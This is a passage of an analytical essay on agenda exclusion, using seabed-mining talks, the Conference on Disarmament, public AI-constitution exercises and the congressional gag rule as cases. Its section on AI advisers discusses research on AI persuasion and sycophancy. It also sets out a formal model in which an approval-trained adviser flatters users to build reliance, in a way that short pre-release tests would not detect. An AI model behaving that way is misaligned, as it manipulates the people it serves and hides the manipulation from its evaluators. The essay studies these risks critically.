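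The ministry called the item a moratorium, but the sponsors had asked only for a general policy. They may have trimmed a larger demand because they expected it to fail, but they may also have wanted the policy for its own sake or thought it the right place to start. Even a moratorium would be less than the preservers demand, since its supporters usually ask for a pause until scientists understand the deep sea better. France came closer to the preservers' position in 2023, when it called for putting marine biodiversity ahead of human activities on the deep seabed.

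The sponsors came back in 2024. According to The Jakarta Post's *Deep sea mining opponents suffer major setback* (2024), supporters of mining had until then kept the ISA from even debating the subject. This time the ISA debated it, although a draft calling for a "dialogue" towards a general policy did not advance. The subject was therefore kept from debate for a year, which is encouraging for anyone who worries that a consensus rule can exclude a subject permanently.

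The sponsors got a hearing but came little closer to a decision. Chile presented the proposal again in July 2025. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 25 July 2025* (2025) reports that China saw no gap in the existing rules, and that China, India, Russia and others wanted to finish the mining regulations first. IISD's *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work on Deep-Sea Mining Code* reports that this was the third session in a row without agreement on the need for a policy. Finishing the regulations first would give companies and governments the certainty about the rules that both want. But companies could then apply to mine before the debate on the policy began, and the sponsors would face the barrier of staked claims.

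Germany's review fared little better. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a review every five years, but in three decades the ISA has completed only one, in 2017. In 2025 China and Japan opposed starting the second, and the Assembly postponed it again. Evidently, a written duty to discuss something doesn't ensure that members will discuss it if they can't agree on when.

### Requests in Geneva

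The Conference on Disarmament also needs consensus on procedural questions. In a June 2024 decision, its members recognised a "longstanding impasse on the commencement of negotiations on any agenda item". The Conference held 42 formal plenary meetings that year.

Each January the Conference on Disarmament adopts much the same list of subjects, from nuclear disarmament to transparency in armaments. At the start of the 2024 session, its president noted a proposal to add an item on AI. The annual report of the Conference on Disarmament (2024) cites the proposal by document number without stating its subject. In 2025, the president noted a proposal for a new item, contained in a different document. In 2026 the Conference adopted the same subjects again, with no item on AI.

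Every president also states that the Conference can discuss any issue under the existing agenda if there is consensus to do so. A member can therefore keep a subject out by withholding consensus, without ever proposing a ban.

Sometimes a proposal lapses without a recorded objection. In 2013 the members considered a draft programme of work known as CD/1952. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament meetings, reports in *No action on CD/1952* that Pakistan, which had blocked every draft programme since 2009, was ready to support this one. But delegates from Russia, Germany and New Zealand spoke of an understanding that no consensus existed, and the Conference never put the draft to a decision. This case falls between a recorded exclusion and a silent one, because the record contains a proposal but no refusal.

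We can compare the model with how the Conference handles requests from non-member states. These states must ask each year for permission to take part, and any member can block them. In 2024 the Conference received 39 requests, invited 22 states and "did not reach agreement" on the other 17. The Conference on Disarmament (2025) reported 32 requests for the following year, of which it accepted 16 and failed to agree on 16. The share of requests that succeeded fell from 56 to 50 per cent even though the number of states left out also fell by one, so the number left out would by itself wrongly suggest that the Conference had become slightly more open.

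The guest lists give a reason to doubt that fear of refusal discouraged seven states from asking to attend. All 16 states that the Conference invited in 2025 had also been guests in 2024. Six other guests from 2024 were not on the 2025 list: Angola, Costa Rica, Ghana, Laos, Libya and Niger. If those six did not ask again, they could account for most of the fall in requests, and they had little reason to fear a refusal because they had just been admitted. If they did ask, the Conference turned away six of its recent guests. The annual report doesn't list the states that asked, so we can't tell which happened. The Conference admitted 16 observers again in 2026, according to mts.kg's *Mongolia Contributes to Global Security* (2026).

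The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, was a guest in both 2024 and 2025. A religious outlook can therefore have its own delegation. But the Church is unusual in having diplomats, and the preservers would have to rely on a friendly state.

None of this was secret. Verbatim records of the Conference's formal meetings are available online, and delegates have complained elsewhere too. In a United Nations transcript, New Zealand's delegate tells the General Assembly's disarmament committee that some states "abuse consensus to block the participation of observers". People in the room know much more than the annual report contains, but they may not know which states considered asking and decided against it.

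### Would the preservers really keep quiet?

In both bodies, people with unwelcome proposals spoke up, some of them year after year. This is a serious problem for the idea that consensus rules produce silence. In July 2026, Palau's president, Surangel Whipps, argued for a precautionary pause at the ISA's Assembly, in front of the countries that want to mine. By the end of that session, 46 countries had called for a moratorium or a pause.

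We can explain this by changing the model's numbers. A believer who thinks that using the galaxies would be sacrilege might value a hearing at 1,000 instead of 100. The threshold then falls from 0.21 to about 0.025, and the believer will speak at almost any odds. A refusal can also be useful, because campaigners can quote it and return the next year. If the group values a recorded refusal at 10, the threshold falls to about 0.14, and all ten groups would speak at p = 0.15 despite the penalty.

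Even if determined people speak up, part of the problem remains, because a penalty silences moderate supporters of a view before it silences the zealots. If only the most extreme preservers speak, other delegates may find the whole outlook easy to dismiss and never learn that many people would have settled for a few hundred untouched galaxies.

A value system is also less likely to go unproposed when more groups might propose it. If ten groups each have an independent 20 per cent chance of proposing it regardless of its odds of success, the chance that none does is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. With only one such group, the chance is 80 per cent. Silence is therefore most plausible for a value system that depends on a single delegation. Five sovereign governments with their own seats sponsored the seabed item, so their persistence is weak evidence of how a movement without a seat would behave.

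Leaks are a similar reason for doubt, since delegates gossip and an outlook that millions of people share would be hard to hide. Mongabay reported on the 2023 stalemate, and RUSI described the meetings in Paris hotels. But in each of these cases people had already proposed or organised something, so there was news to report. We would not expect to hear about a delegation that talked itself out of writing a draft. The known cases are bound to be the more visible ones, and we can't tell from them how many others went unreported.

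Most people may also not care. Suppose a group would gain only 4 from a hearing but lose 5 by making a proposal. It would not make one even if the proposal were certain to succeed. Ten such groups would leave the same empty record as ten groups that care deeply but put their chances at 0.15. Indifference is a reasonable first guess for distant galaxies, because hardly anyone today has a view about them. It is a worse guess for a religion that has long spoken up elsewhere.

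The preservers might even keep quiet for tactical reasons. A proposal to leave most galaxies alone would remind every company that the galaxies are still unclaimed, and could start the rush the preservers want to prevent. They might do better to support a dull procedural clause that delays all claims, and raise the larger question once it is in force. Nobody at the talks would have suppressed their proposal, but the companies' readiness to rush would have given the preservers more reason to hide it.

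## Could AI advisers and drafting tools filter which values are voiced?

A delegation that is unsure whether to raise an awkward proposal will probably ask an AI first. It may ask how the others would react, have the AI write the draft, and rely on an AI summary of everyone else's submissions. The preservers' demand could disappear at any of these points, for instance if the AI advises that it has no chance or the summary omits it. That would be the second dimension of power, since the preservers would still want the galaxies left alone. If years of such conversations led them to think of galaxies as raw material, that would be the third dimension.

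We can study the first possibility by looking at who writes the options and what happens to people's submissions. The second requires experiments that measure opinions before and after people use an AI, and even these can't show what people's real interests are.

Nobody has used AI in talks on dividing the future. The closest precedents for the first possibility are exercises in which AI companies asked the public how their models should behave.

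### Rules for a chatbot

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, trains its models on a written set of principles it calls a constitution. In 2023 it worked with a research group, the Collective Intelligence Project, to have about 1,000 American adults help write one. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own.

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) wrote 21 opening statements themselves. They drew seven from principles in Anthropic's existing constitution and meant the others to cover a range of views. For example, one put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. None of the 21 mentioned animals, religion or the distant future.

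The opening statements changed what participants wrote. In trial runs without them, participants were often confused and made proposals outside the intended scope, so the researchers added examples to change this. The researchers doubted that the statements made much difference to the result, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them, and that may be true of the votes.

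They also limited participation to people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. Trial runs without this filter had produced a lot of gibberish. But the filter also excluded anyone who would be affected by AI but had not been following it.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account, reports that the Collective Intelligence Project did the moderating alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic beforehand. The project removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly formatted or technically infeasible, and those about a product's capabilities rather than values. Few people would object to removing duplicates and nonsense, but irrelevance and infeasibility are harder to judge. For example, the moderators removed "The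 AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of doing so. An AI agent with access to email could do it now, so that reason no longer applies.

The remaining statements had to win support from both of the opinion groups that Polis had identified in the votes. The researchers multiplied the estimated probability that a member of one group would agree by the same probability for the other:

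score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at about 0.72, above the median score of 0.70, so more than half of the statements fell short. After merging similar statements, they had a constitution of 75 principles (Anthropic, 2023).

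A statement with 86 per cent support in both groups scores 0.74 and is included. One with 95 per cent support in one group and 75 per cent in the other scores 0.71 and is left out, although its average support is almost the same. The method therefore protects a large minority from the majority, but not a small minority spread across both groups. If only 2 per cent of each group supported the preservers, their statement would score 0.0004.

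Such a defeat would at least be recorded. The researchers published the statements, the votes and a list of their own judgment calls, so anyone can find out that "AI should be an ordained minister" failed for lack of support. Exclusions caused by the wording of the task are harder to trace. The task invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", and each rule had to be rewritten as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". A demand that the company stop building such models could not take that form. Similarly, a proposal form that required a plan for using the stars would exclude a wish to leave them alone.

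Many people do seem to make this kind of demand. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63 per cent of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. We can't infer that the 2023 participants would have agreed, but the exercise gave them no way to make such a pause a rule.

A principle could also be adopted and still have little effect. Anthropic trained the model using the same large set of prompts for the public's constitution as for its own. It later called this a likely mistake, since some of the public's principles might not be relevant to any of those prompts and so would barely change the model. Bachrach and Baratz had warned that officials can ruin a policy while carrying it out, though nobody seems to have intended that here.

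The public's input did make some difference. Only about half of the concepts in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, and it put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the one trained on Anthropic's on all nine dimensions tested, and did about as well on language and mathematics tests.

### Letting a model draft the changes

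AI had a larger part in OpenAI's own exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI had chosen the prompts, and AI had written four possible answers to each. Participants ranked the answers, gave their reasons and could write their own criteria for a good answer, but OpenAI did not ask them to propose rules.

A model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. On average, its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the rules, and tested which changes brought the model's rankings closer to the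 participants'.

A researcher also read the responses and drafted changes by hand. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. This is only one case, but it shows that a drafting tool can overlook something people care about. The researcher caught the omission by doing the same work in parallel, which OpenAI notes won't be practical with many more participants.

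OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final choice, adopting some changes, deferring some and rejecting others. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the rejected changes would have allowed tailored political content and erotica for adults. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for keeping this review, because people who rank single answers can't see risks, such as mass manipulation, that arise only when millions use a model. But OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

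The exercise also focused on preferences that most participants shared, and left their disagreements for future research. A small group's unusual value would have shown up only if a prompt raised it and the pattern in the group's answers was strong enough for the model or the researcher to detect. If no prompt raised it, the data would contain no disagreement about it for that research to investigate.

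AI is now involved in writing the rules themselves. The title page of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among the authors but doesn't indicate which ideas came from them, so we can't tell whether they narrowed or widened the range of values. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article that discusses this constitution, argues that the more thorough such a document is, the more it seems to settle questions that the public should still be debating. That resembles the barrier of the settled draft, since critics argue over clauses when they might have asked who should write the document.

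One response is to take the task away from the companies. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Its members would still need briefings and summaries, and would probably use AI to prepare them.

### Writing the option that nobody proposed

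AI drafting can also add to the agenda. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator for small groups discussing British political questions. Each person wrote an opinion privately. The AI wrote several possible group statements, predicted how each person would rank them, and put forward the one with the best predicted ranking overall. People criticised that statement, and the AI revised it.

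Across the experiments, which involved 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The researchers also analysed the texts and found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's. This is encouraging for a minority that has a place in the discussion. But the researchers chose the questions, so the experiments cannot show whether an AI mediator would help people who want to discuss something else.

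Ordinary voting theory assumes a fixed list of options, which may leave out what some people want. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) has a language model write new options. Suppose 100 people have described their opinions and we want five statements to represent them. The model looks for a statement that 20 of them would all strongly support. It then sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search among everyone left, until each person has been assigned a statement.

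The mathematics guarantees that no group of 20 with a common view will be ignored if the model can find the best statement and correctly predict who would support it. In a study of how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 people felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by five statements.

This guarantee could have helped the preservers in the earlier bargaining example, who got 2 instead of 6 because nobody had listed an equal division of the stars. But it only covers groups that are large enough. If the preservers are 2 people in 100, they are far short of the 20 they need, and the list would need 50 statements to guarantee that theirs was included. The seven people in the study who did not feel well represented may matter more here than the 93 who did. A longer list would help them, but people use summaries to avoid reading 50 statements.

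### Do conversations with AI change what people want?

There is good evidence that conversations with AI can change political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. A conversation moved opinions roughly 40 to 50 per cent further than a short message written by the same model. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

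Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual had much less effect. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy. This matters for the third dimension of power because a model that persuades people with false claims is exercising the power to mislead that Lukes had in mind, whereas one that uses true claims may simply be informing them.

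These models had instructions to persuade, and participants knew that they were discussing a political issue. A writing assistant can influence people less obviously. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested phrases favouring one side, and both their texts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards leaned towards that side. In two later experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants, most people did not notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them about the bias did not prevent the shift.

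All these experiments measured opinions on particular questions, mostly soon afterwards. Changing such an opinion is a much smaller shift than changing what someone thinks the universe is for, and a lifelong believer may be much harder to influence than someone with a mild view of social media. But a person might use an assistant every day for years, and no experiment has yet reproduced that.

MacAskill expects the effect to be large. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he argues that people will hand over more and more decisions to AI advisers, and that many will be happy to be guided because they have no strong views. He says a few people in each leading company currently decide the character of these advisers. He wants advisers to help people reflect on their values, but thinks it would be a mistake for them to tell people which moral theory is true.

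That is a sensible aim, but an adviser that helps someone reflect still has to choose which considerations to raise. If it asks a preserver how many happy people could live in an empty galaxy, but never asks a settler what would be lost by filling one, it will favour one side without recommending anything. The opposite fault is also possible. MacAskill worries about sycophantic models, which tell users their ideas are brilliant and reinforce the opinions they already have. Such an adviser would be unlikely to talk the preservers out of their beliefs, but it might send them into the talks far too confident.

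The most extreme version of the third dimension would create contented minds instead of persuading existing ones. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought points out that people could design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude. Moral progress has often depended on mistreated groups speaking up for themselves, which these minds would never do. The usual test for a hidden grievance is to weaken the control and see what people then choose, but it would fail here because the designers would have built the contentment in.

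### One adviser for ten groups

AI could also make people's proposals more alike without favouring a side. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 language models open-ended questions and found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, for example, most compared it to a river or a weaver. People who consult several models may therefore get less variety than they expect.

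This could affect whether any group speaks. In the earlier model of when a group makes a proposal, a group stays silent if it puts its chance of a hearing below about 0.21. Suppose the true chance is 0.15. If ten groups judge for themselves, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of overestimating enough to speak, the chance that all of them stay silent is about 11 per cent, as in the earlier calculation. If all ten rely on one adviser with the same 20 per cent chance of overestimating that much, they share its mistakes, and the chance that all stay silent rises to 80 per cent.

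The adviser in this example is honest and may be very accurate. The more accurate it is, the more reliably it keeps the groups silent, because it correctly tells each one that speaking would do it more harm than good. Each group does better by its own calculation if it follows the advice, but the other delegations never learn that the value system has any supporters. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured this effect in a real negotiation. The experiments show only that current models give similar enough answers to make this a reasonable concern.

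### Advice that you are free to ignore

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (August 2026), the mathematician Adam Oberman uses a formal model to challenge the common assumption that an AI that can only give advice is safe because nobody has to take the advice. He gives the example of driving directions. A driver checks them at first, stops checking because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the way without them.

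Let ε be the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each exchange it changes according to

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.01, δ is 0 and ε starts at 0, the person follows the advice about 10 per cent of the time after 11 exchanges and half the time after 69.

Oberman measures a person's power to achieve a goal by what they can guarantee, which is how well they could do if the adviser chose the worst possible messages for that goal. In the paper's simplest example, a person acting alone would choose the valued option every time. If they follow the adviser's recommendation a fraction ε of the time, the value they can guarantee per round is 1 − ε. Suppose a delegate would raise the preservers' demand at every session if left alone, but follows an AI's recommendation 30 per cent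 of the time. The delegate can then guarantee raising it at only 70 per cent of sessions.

This guarantee falls as reliance grows, whatever the person's goal, as long as the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done. It falls even if the adviser is kind and always recommends what the person would have chosen, because the person could not resist if the adviser changed. This fits Lukes's later view of power as a capacity.

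An adviser can build reliance without having a political aim. Oberman assumes that it is trained to win approval and that people who rely on it rate its answers more generously. A message that builds reliance, perhaps by flattering the user, is slightly less useful, so it earns less approval now but brings more later. Whether this raises total approval depends on how long the relationship lasts. With one set of numbers, the adviser's best strategy is just to answer if the conversation has 15 rounds, but to start building reliance if it has 16. A company that tested the adviser only in short conversations would not detect the problem.

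For the same reason, checking the adviser once before release does not limit how much influence it gains afterwards. An outside cap on its influence would limit how much of their guarantee the person loses, and wiping its memory often enough would remove the incentive to build reliance. Neither would restore what the person has already lost, which is a serious problem if the talks end in lock-in, because a delegate who regains independence a year later will be too late to make the proposal.

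Oberman connects the model to the older debate, matching Dahl's kind of power to ε. Agenda control, as Bachrach and Baratz described it, corresponds to cases where what a person can guarantee shrinks before anyone contests a particular choice. Lukes's third dimension of power involves changing a person's goals, which the model holds fixed, so Oberman leaves it for future work.

The model seems to match agenda control only partly. It covers a delegate who knows about an option and drops it on advice. But it assumes that the person has a fixed set of possible actions and a fallback plan that does not depend on what the adviser says. It therefore cannot represent a delegate who never thinks of an option because every summary left it out, which is the case closest to a silent exclusion. The model also omits people who use advice to form their own plans, which a good adviser would encourage.

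These results are mathematical proofs about an assumed pattern of reliance, which Oberman calls "deliberately a caricature". They show how influence could grow unnoticed, but not whether or how fast it does so among real diplomats.

Another question is whom to hold responsible. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as actors in society alongside people, states and businesses, because they can shape preferences and constrain choices, but it does not claim that they are persons. On Lukes's account, though, we would still look for someone who could have acted differently, such as the company that trained an adviser to win approval or the organisers who let one model summarise every submission.

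### Delegates that look for trades

The same technology could bring many more values into the talks. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine enormous numbers of superintelligent delegates with plenty of time to look for deals that benefit both sides. People miss such deals now because looking for them takes a lot of effort and because they can't trust each other to keep a bargain. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect AI to make the search easy and contracts almost unbreakable.

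The scale of the search supports this. Two hundred delegations can form 19,900 pairs. One person spending an hour on each pair would need about ten working years, far longer than the one-month convention MacAskill proposed. Thousands of AI delegates could cover every pair in an afternoon, then start on deals among three or more parties.

The essay compares a minority that trades in this way to a collector who wants every Roman coin that shows Julius Caesar. The collector has a tiny share of the world's wealth but may end up with most of the coins, because nearly every owner would rather have the money. Similarly, some groups might want rocky planets to live on while others want to preserve the most beautiful regions of space. A minority that cares about digital minds could get them better treatment if the indifferent majority has to give up little for it.

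Delegates might also find what the essay calls hybrid goods, which satisfy two outlooks with the same resources. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they could build a society whose members have both. Trade works best between groups that want different things, so the preservers should look for partners whose interests are quite unlike their own. They might not think to do this without help.

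AI delegates could also reduce the fear of speaking. If a group's delegate could anonymously ask the other delegates for a hearing, the group might no longer risk its other bargains by asking. As in the earlier model without a penalty, groups with a chance of 0.15 would then speak, and the others would learn of any trade these groups could offer.

This hopeful case goes further beyond the evidence than the worry about persuasion does. Experiments have shown that language models can write statements that small groups accept and can shift opinions measurably, but not that AI delegates can find large moral trades between real communities, or that the communities would honour them. The essay's argument depends on AI far more capable than the mediator of 2024, and on institutions that don't exist yet. But models have improved a great deal since then, and nothing in the experiments suggests that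 finding such trades is impossible.

The search also leaves out anyone without a delegate. If only governments have delegates, it will cover 19,900 pairs of governments but not the preservers. Another party's delegate might notice that leaving galaxies untouched would be an easy concession, but it would have little reason to offer this to people who have no delegate.

Whom the AI works for may therefore matter more than how clever it is. According to the essay, politicians choose advisers who broadly share their worldview and ask them how to advance it, not whether it is wrong. This would protect the preservers, since a delegate of their own would look for ways to get the galaxies onto the agenda. But if the organisers used a single model to condense ten thousand submissions into two pages, it could leave out the preservers just to save space, and the delegates would have no way of knowing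 unless someone kept the original submissions.

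## When is it legitimate to keep a value system off the agenda?

A month-long convention could not hear ten thousand submissions, so its organisers would have to leave most out, and not every omission would be unjust. Some omissions might help everyone at the talks, including the people whose subject goes undiscussed.

In *Gag Rules or The Politics of Omission*, the political theorist Stephen Holmes (1988) defends keeping some subjects off the agenda. He gives the example of old friends in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who avoid discussing Israel so that they can stay friends. He points out that a group cannot discuss everything at once, and that one awkward subject can take up all of its attention. Other subjects would offend some members so badly that the group might never cooperate as well again. By keeping quiet, people can secure "forms of cooperation and fellowship otherwise beyond reach".

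Holmes's friends are in an unusually good position, though. Each presumably knows what the others think, any of them could bring up Israel tomorrow, and the silence disadvantages them all about equally. Silence about distant galaxies at the allocation talks would disadvantage some delegations more than others, because delay favours the settlers if settlement may go ahead in the meantime and the preservers if it may not.

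In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), the philosopher John Rawls similarly argues that a just constitution takes certain questions off the political agenda, and he credits Holmes with this view of basic rights. Equal liberty of conscience removes the question of which religion is true from the agenda, and equal civil liberties remove the option of slavery or serfdom. Rawls means that these are no longer proper subjects for a majority vote, and that the main parties treat them as settled. Citizens can still argue about them, because the same constitution protects free speech.

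If a majority could reopen these rights whenever it liked, every election might decide whether some people kept their freedom. Rawls thought this would make public life more hostile and less secure. But he denied that conflict alone is a reason to take a question off the agenda. Citizens need a conception of justice to work out which questions they can reasonably remove, and why.

Rawls also offers a way to tell a principled agreement from a truce, which is to ask whether each side would still keep it after becoming stronger. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should repress false doctrine, so each side would have accepted toleration only until it was strong enough to repress the other. The same test applies to any exclusion at the talks. Suppose the delegations agree never to vote on whose religion should shape the galaxies. If the largest delegation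 would abandon this rule once it had a majority, the others have a truce. That may still be worth having, but they shouldn't rely on it after the balance of power changes.

### Harm from coming to the table

Some value systems might do harm just by taking part, because their presence changes what everyone else gets. Suppose two delegations are dividing resources worth 10, and both get zero if they fail to agree. Nash bargaining gives each of them 5. Now one delegation credibly threatens that, if the talks fail, it will do something that the other rates at −4 and that costs the threatener nothing. If a is the threatener's share, the method now maximises

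a × (10 − a + 4)

This gives the threatener 7 and the victim 3. The threatener has gained 2 without offering anything or carrying out the threat.

A group that wants other people to suffer could have the same effect, since the others would give it resources to hold back. People who had no such wish would then have a reason to pretend that they did. Forethought argues that even a few executed threats could do great damage, because many moral views give bad things more weight than good things, and because some bad things may take fewer resources to produce. People with better values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

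In the 3:16am interview *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, the philosopher Jonathan Quong says that neo-Nazis have no protected right to hold marches claiming that other citizens lack equal standing. He compares such a right to a right to steal people's property on the grounds that their interests don't matter.

These are good reasons to exclude certain conduct, but they less often justify excluding a whole value system. In the bargaining example, the organisers could refuse to count the threat when they set the no-deal values. The division would return to 5 each, and the threatening delegation could still argue for whatever it wanted. Only a delegation whose sole wish was for others to suffer would have nothing left to ask for.

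A rule against threats would be hard to draft. On Forethought's account, the victim of a threat will probably think the world is worse than if the other party had never existed. Withdrawing aid usually wouldn't count as a threat under this test, because without the donor there would have been no aid. But Bachrach and Baratz would say that a delegation that keeps quiet for fear of losing aid has given in to power. A rule based on Forethought's test would therefore leave rich delegations free to use one of the easiest ways they have to silence others. Forethought also doubts that every party would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

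Forethought also mentions the danger that some ideas might spread so easily that considering one makes a person very likely to adopt it. This is a poor basis for a rule for excluding ideas, because an idea may persuade people because it is true, and a body that could exclude ideas for being too persuasive could exclude any idea that was gaining support.

### Who decides what is reasonable?

Rawls's 1997 essay *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* makes reciprocity an essential part of public reasoning. Roughly, people should propose terms that they think others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. Rawls calls doctrines that cannot meet this standard unreasonable. But someone has to apply the standard, and critics of deliberative democracy, the view that decisions should come out of public reasoning, have asked who usually does.

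According to Scudder (2015), Lynn Sanders in 1997 and Iris Young in 2000 objected that a forum that admits only rational argument favours people who already have power, including white men, and excludes those who speak with emotion or rhetoric. A preserver who says that mining a galaxy would be like stripping an altar may sound less reasonable to a committee of economists than a settler with a cost estimate. The committee could dismiss the preserver because of how they spoke, without considering their demand. Scudder also reports the complaint that a drive for consensus produces "remainders", people whom the rest end up ignoring.

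Sanders and Young argue that a rule about form can keep out content without mentioning it. They can argue this without holding that every way of speaking is an equally good guide to the truth. One way to check would be to have an economist restate the preservers' demand as a claim about irreversible loss. If the committee then took the demand seriously, its original form had been the barrier.

Rawls admits that a political body cannot always stay neutral. Someone may insist that the salvation of a whole people depends on a question, and that civil strife is justified if it is needed to settle the question correctly. Rawls says we may then have no alternative but to deny the claim, and so assert part of our own religious or philosophical view. If the preservers made the same claim about the galaxies, the organisers could not keep the demand off the agenda without implying that the preservers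 were wrong.

The philosopher Michael Sandel (1994), reviewing Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, makes a similar point using the example of slavery. In his 1858 debates with Abraham Lincoln, Stephen Douglas argued that national politics should take no moral position on slavery and leave it to local voters. Sandel asks how Rawls can reject Douglas's position without relying on a broader moral view. Rawls can answer that equal liberty rules out slavery. That answer is convincing now, but in 1858 many politicians denied that black people were entitled to equal liberty, so somebody had to win the moral argument before the country could treat the question as settled.

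Abolition was nearly unspeakable in the South. When the American Anti-Slavery Society mailed its literature to southern citizens in 1835, postmasters confiscated and destroyed it. Several communities offered $50,000, dead or alive, for Arthur Tappan, a New York merchant who helped fund the society. *The Gag Rule, Congressional Politics, and the Growth of Anti-Slavery Popular Politics* (Jenkins and Stewart, 2003) describes the campaign. A view that people are forbidden to voice can be held by nearly everybody in a later century.

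The general argument against excluding a value system is that the people who exclude it might be wrong about it. Suppose the organisers exclude 20 value systems, and are right to be 95 per cent confident that each has nothing to offer. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one exclusion is a mistake is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Somebody can still correct the mistake until lock-in.

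Excluding a value system can also destroy the evidence that excluding it was a mistake. Forethought notes that the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the federal government, and that most Mormons now disapprove of it. They may well be right. But if the talks excluded a religion's central demand and its members no longer believed in it a century later, a reviewer could not treat their agreement as independent support for the exclusion.

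Many forbidden views were wrong, so the possibility of error doesn't mean that every one deserves a hearing. Forethought also warns that we judge past changes by values that those same changes gave us, so we would tend to see progress whether or not there had been any. This should make us less sure of our own list of unspeakable views, but it doesn't help us decide which ones to remove.

### The gag rule

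The US House of Representatives' gag rule is the best-known open attempt to keep a moral question off an agenda. After the mailing failed, the American Anti-Slavery Society turned to petitions, mostly asking Congress to abolish slavery in the District of Columbia, where it clearly had the power to act. The House usually sent awkward petitions to a committee, printed them and then ignored them. In December 1835 James Henry Hammond of South Carolina demanded that it refuse even to receive antislavery petitions.

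The rule the House adopted in May 1836 was milder. Members could still present the petitions, but the House would set them aside at once without printing them, sending them to a committee or taking further action. The committee that proposed it, under Henry Pinckney of South Carolina, wanted to restore "tranquility to the public mind". Northern Democrats who supported the rule also complained that the petitions took up too much time, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Gag Rule in Congress*. Martin Van Buren, who was about to become president, also wanted to keep slavery from splitting the northern and southern wings of his party.

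The resolution lasted only one session, so the House had to keep voting on it. The table gives some of the votes that Jenkins and Stewart report.

| Date | Question | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1836 | Set aside all petitions about slavery | 117–68 | First gag rule |
| January 1837 | The same rule again | 129–69 | Renewed |
| December 1837 | Cover the territories too | 122–74 | Renewed and widened |
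| January 1840 | Refuse to receive the petitions at all | 114–108 | Became a standing rule |
| 7 June 1841 | Adopt the House's rules without the ban | 121–95 | Ban dropped |
| 14 June 1841 | Reconsider that vote | 104–102 | Ban back two days later |
| December 1843 | Leave the ban out of the new rules | 91–95 | Ban kept |
| February 1844 | Shelve a set of rules without the ban | 88–87 | Ban kept |
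| December 1844 | Repeal | 108–80 | Ban ended |

John Quincy Adams, a former president who now represented Massachusetts in the House, led the opposition. According to the National Archives' *Resolution by Representative John Quincy Adams holding the gag rule unconstitutional*, he held that everyone, slave or free, had a right to petition, and that Congress should receive petitions even if it intended to do nothing about them. Adams asked the Speaker to rule on petitions one at a time. In February 1837 he tried to introduce one that appeared to come from slaves. Southern members tried and failed to censure him, but the House voted that slaves had no right to petition it.

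House procedure happened to help him. The House called for petitions state by state from north to south, so the states most opposed to slavery went first. Every quarrel over their petitions delayed the southern members who wanted to present their own.

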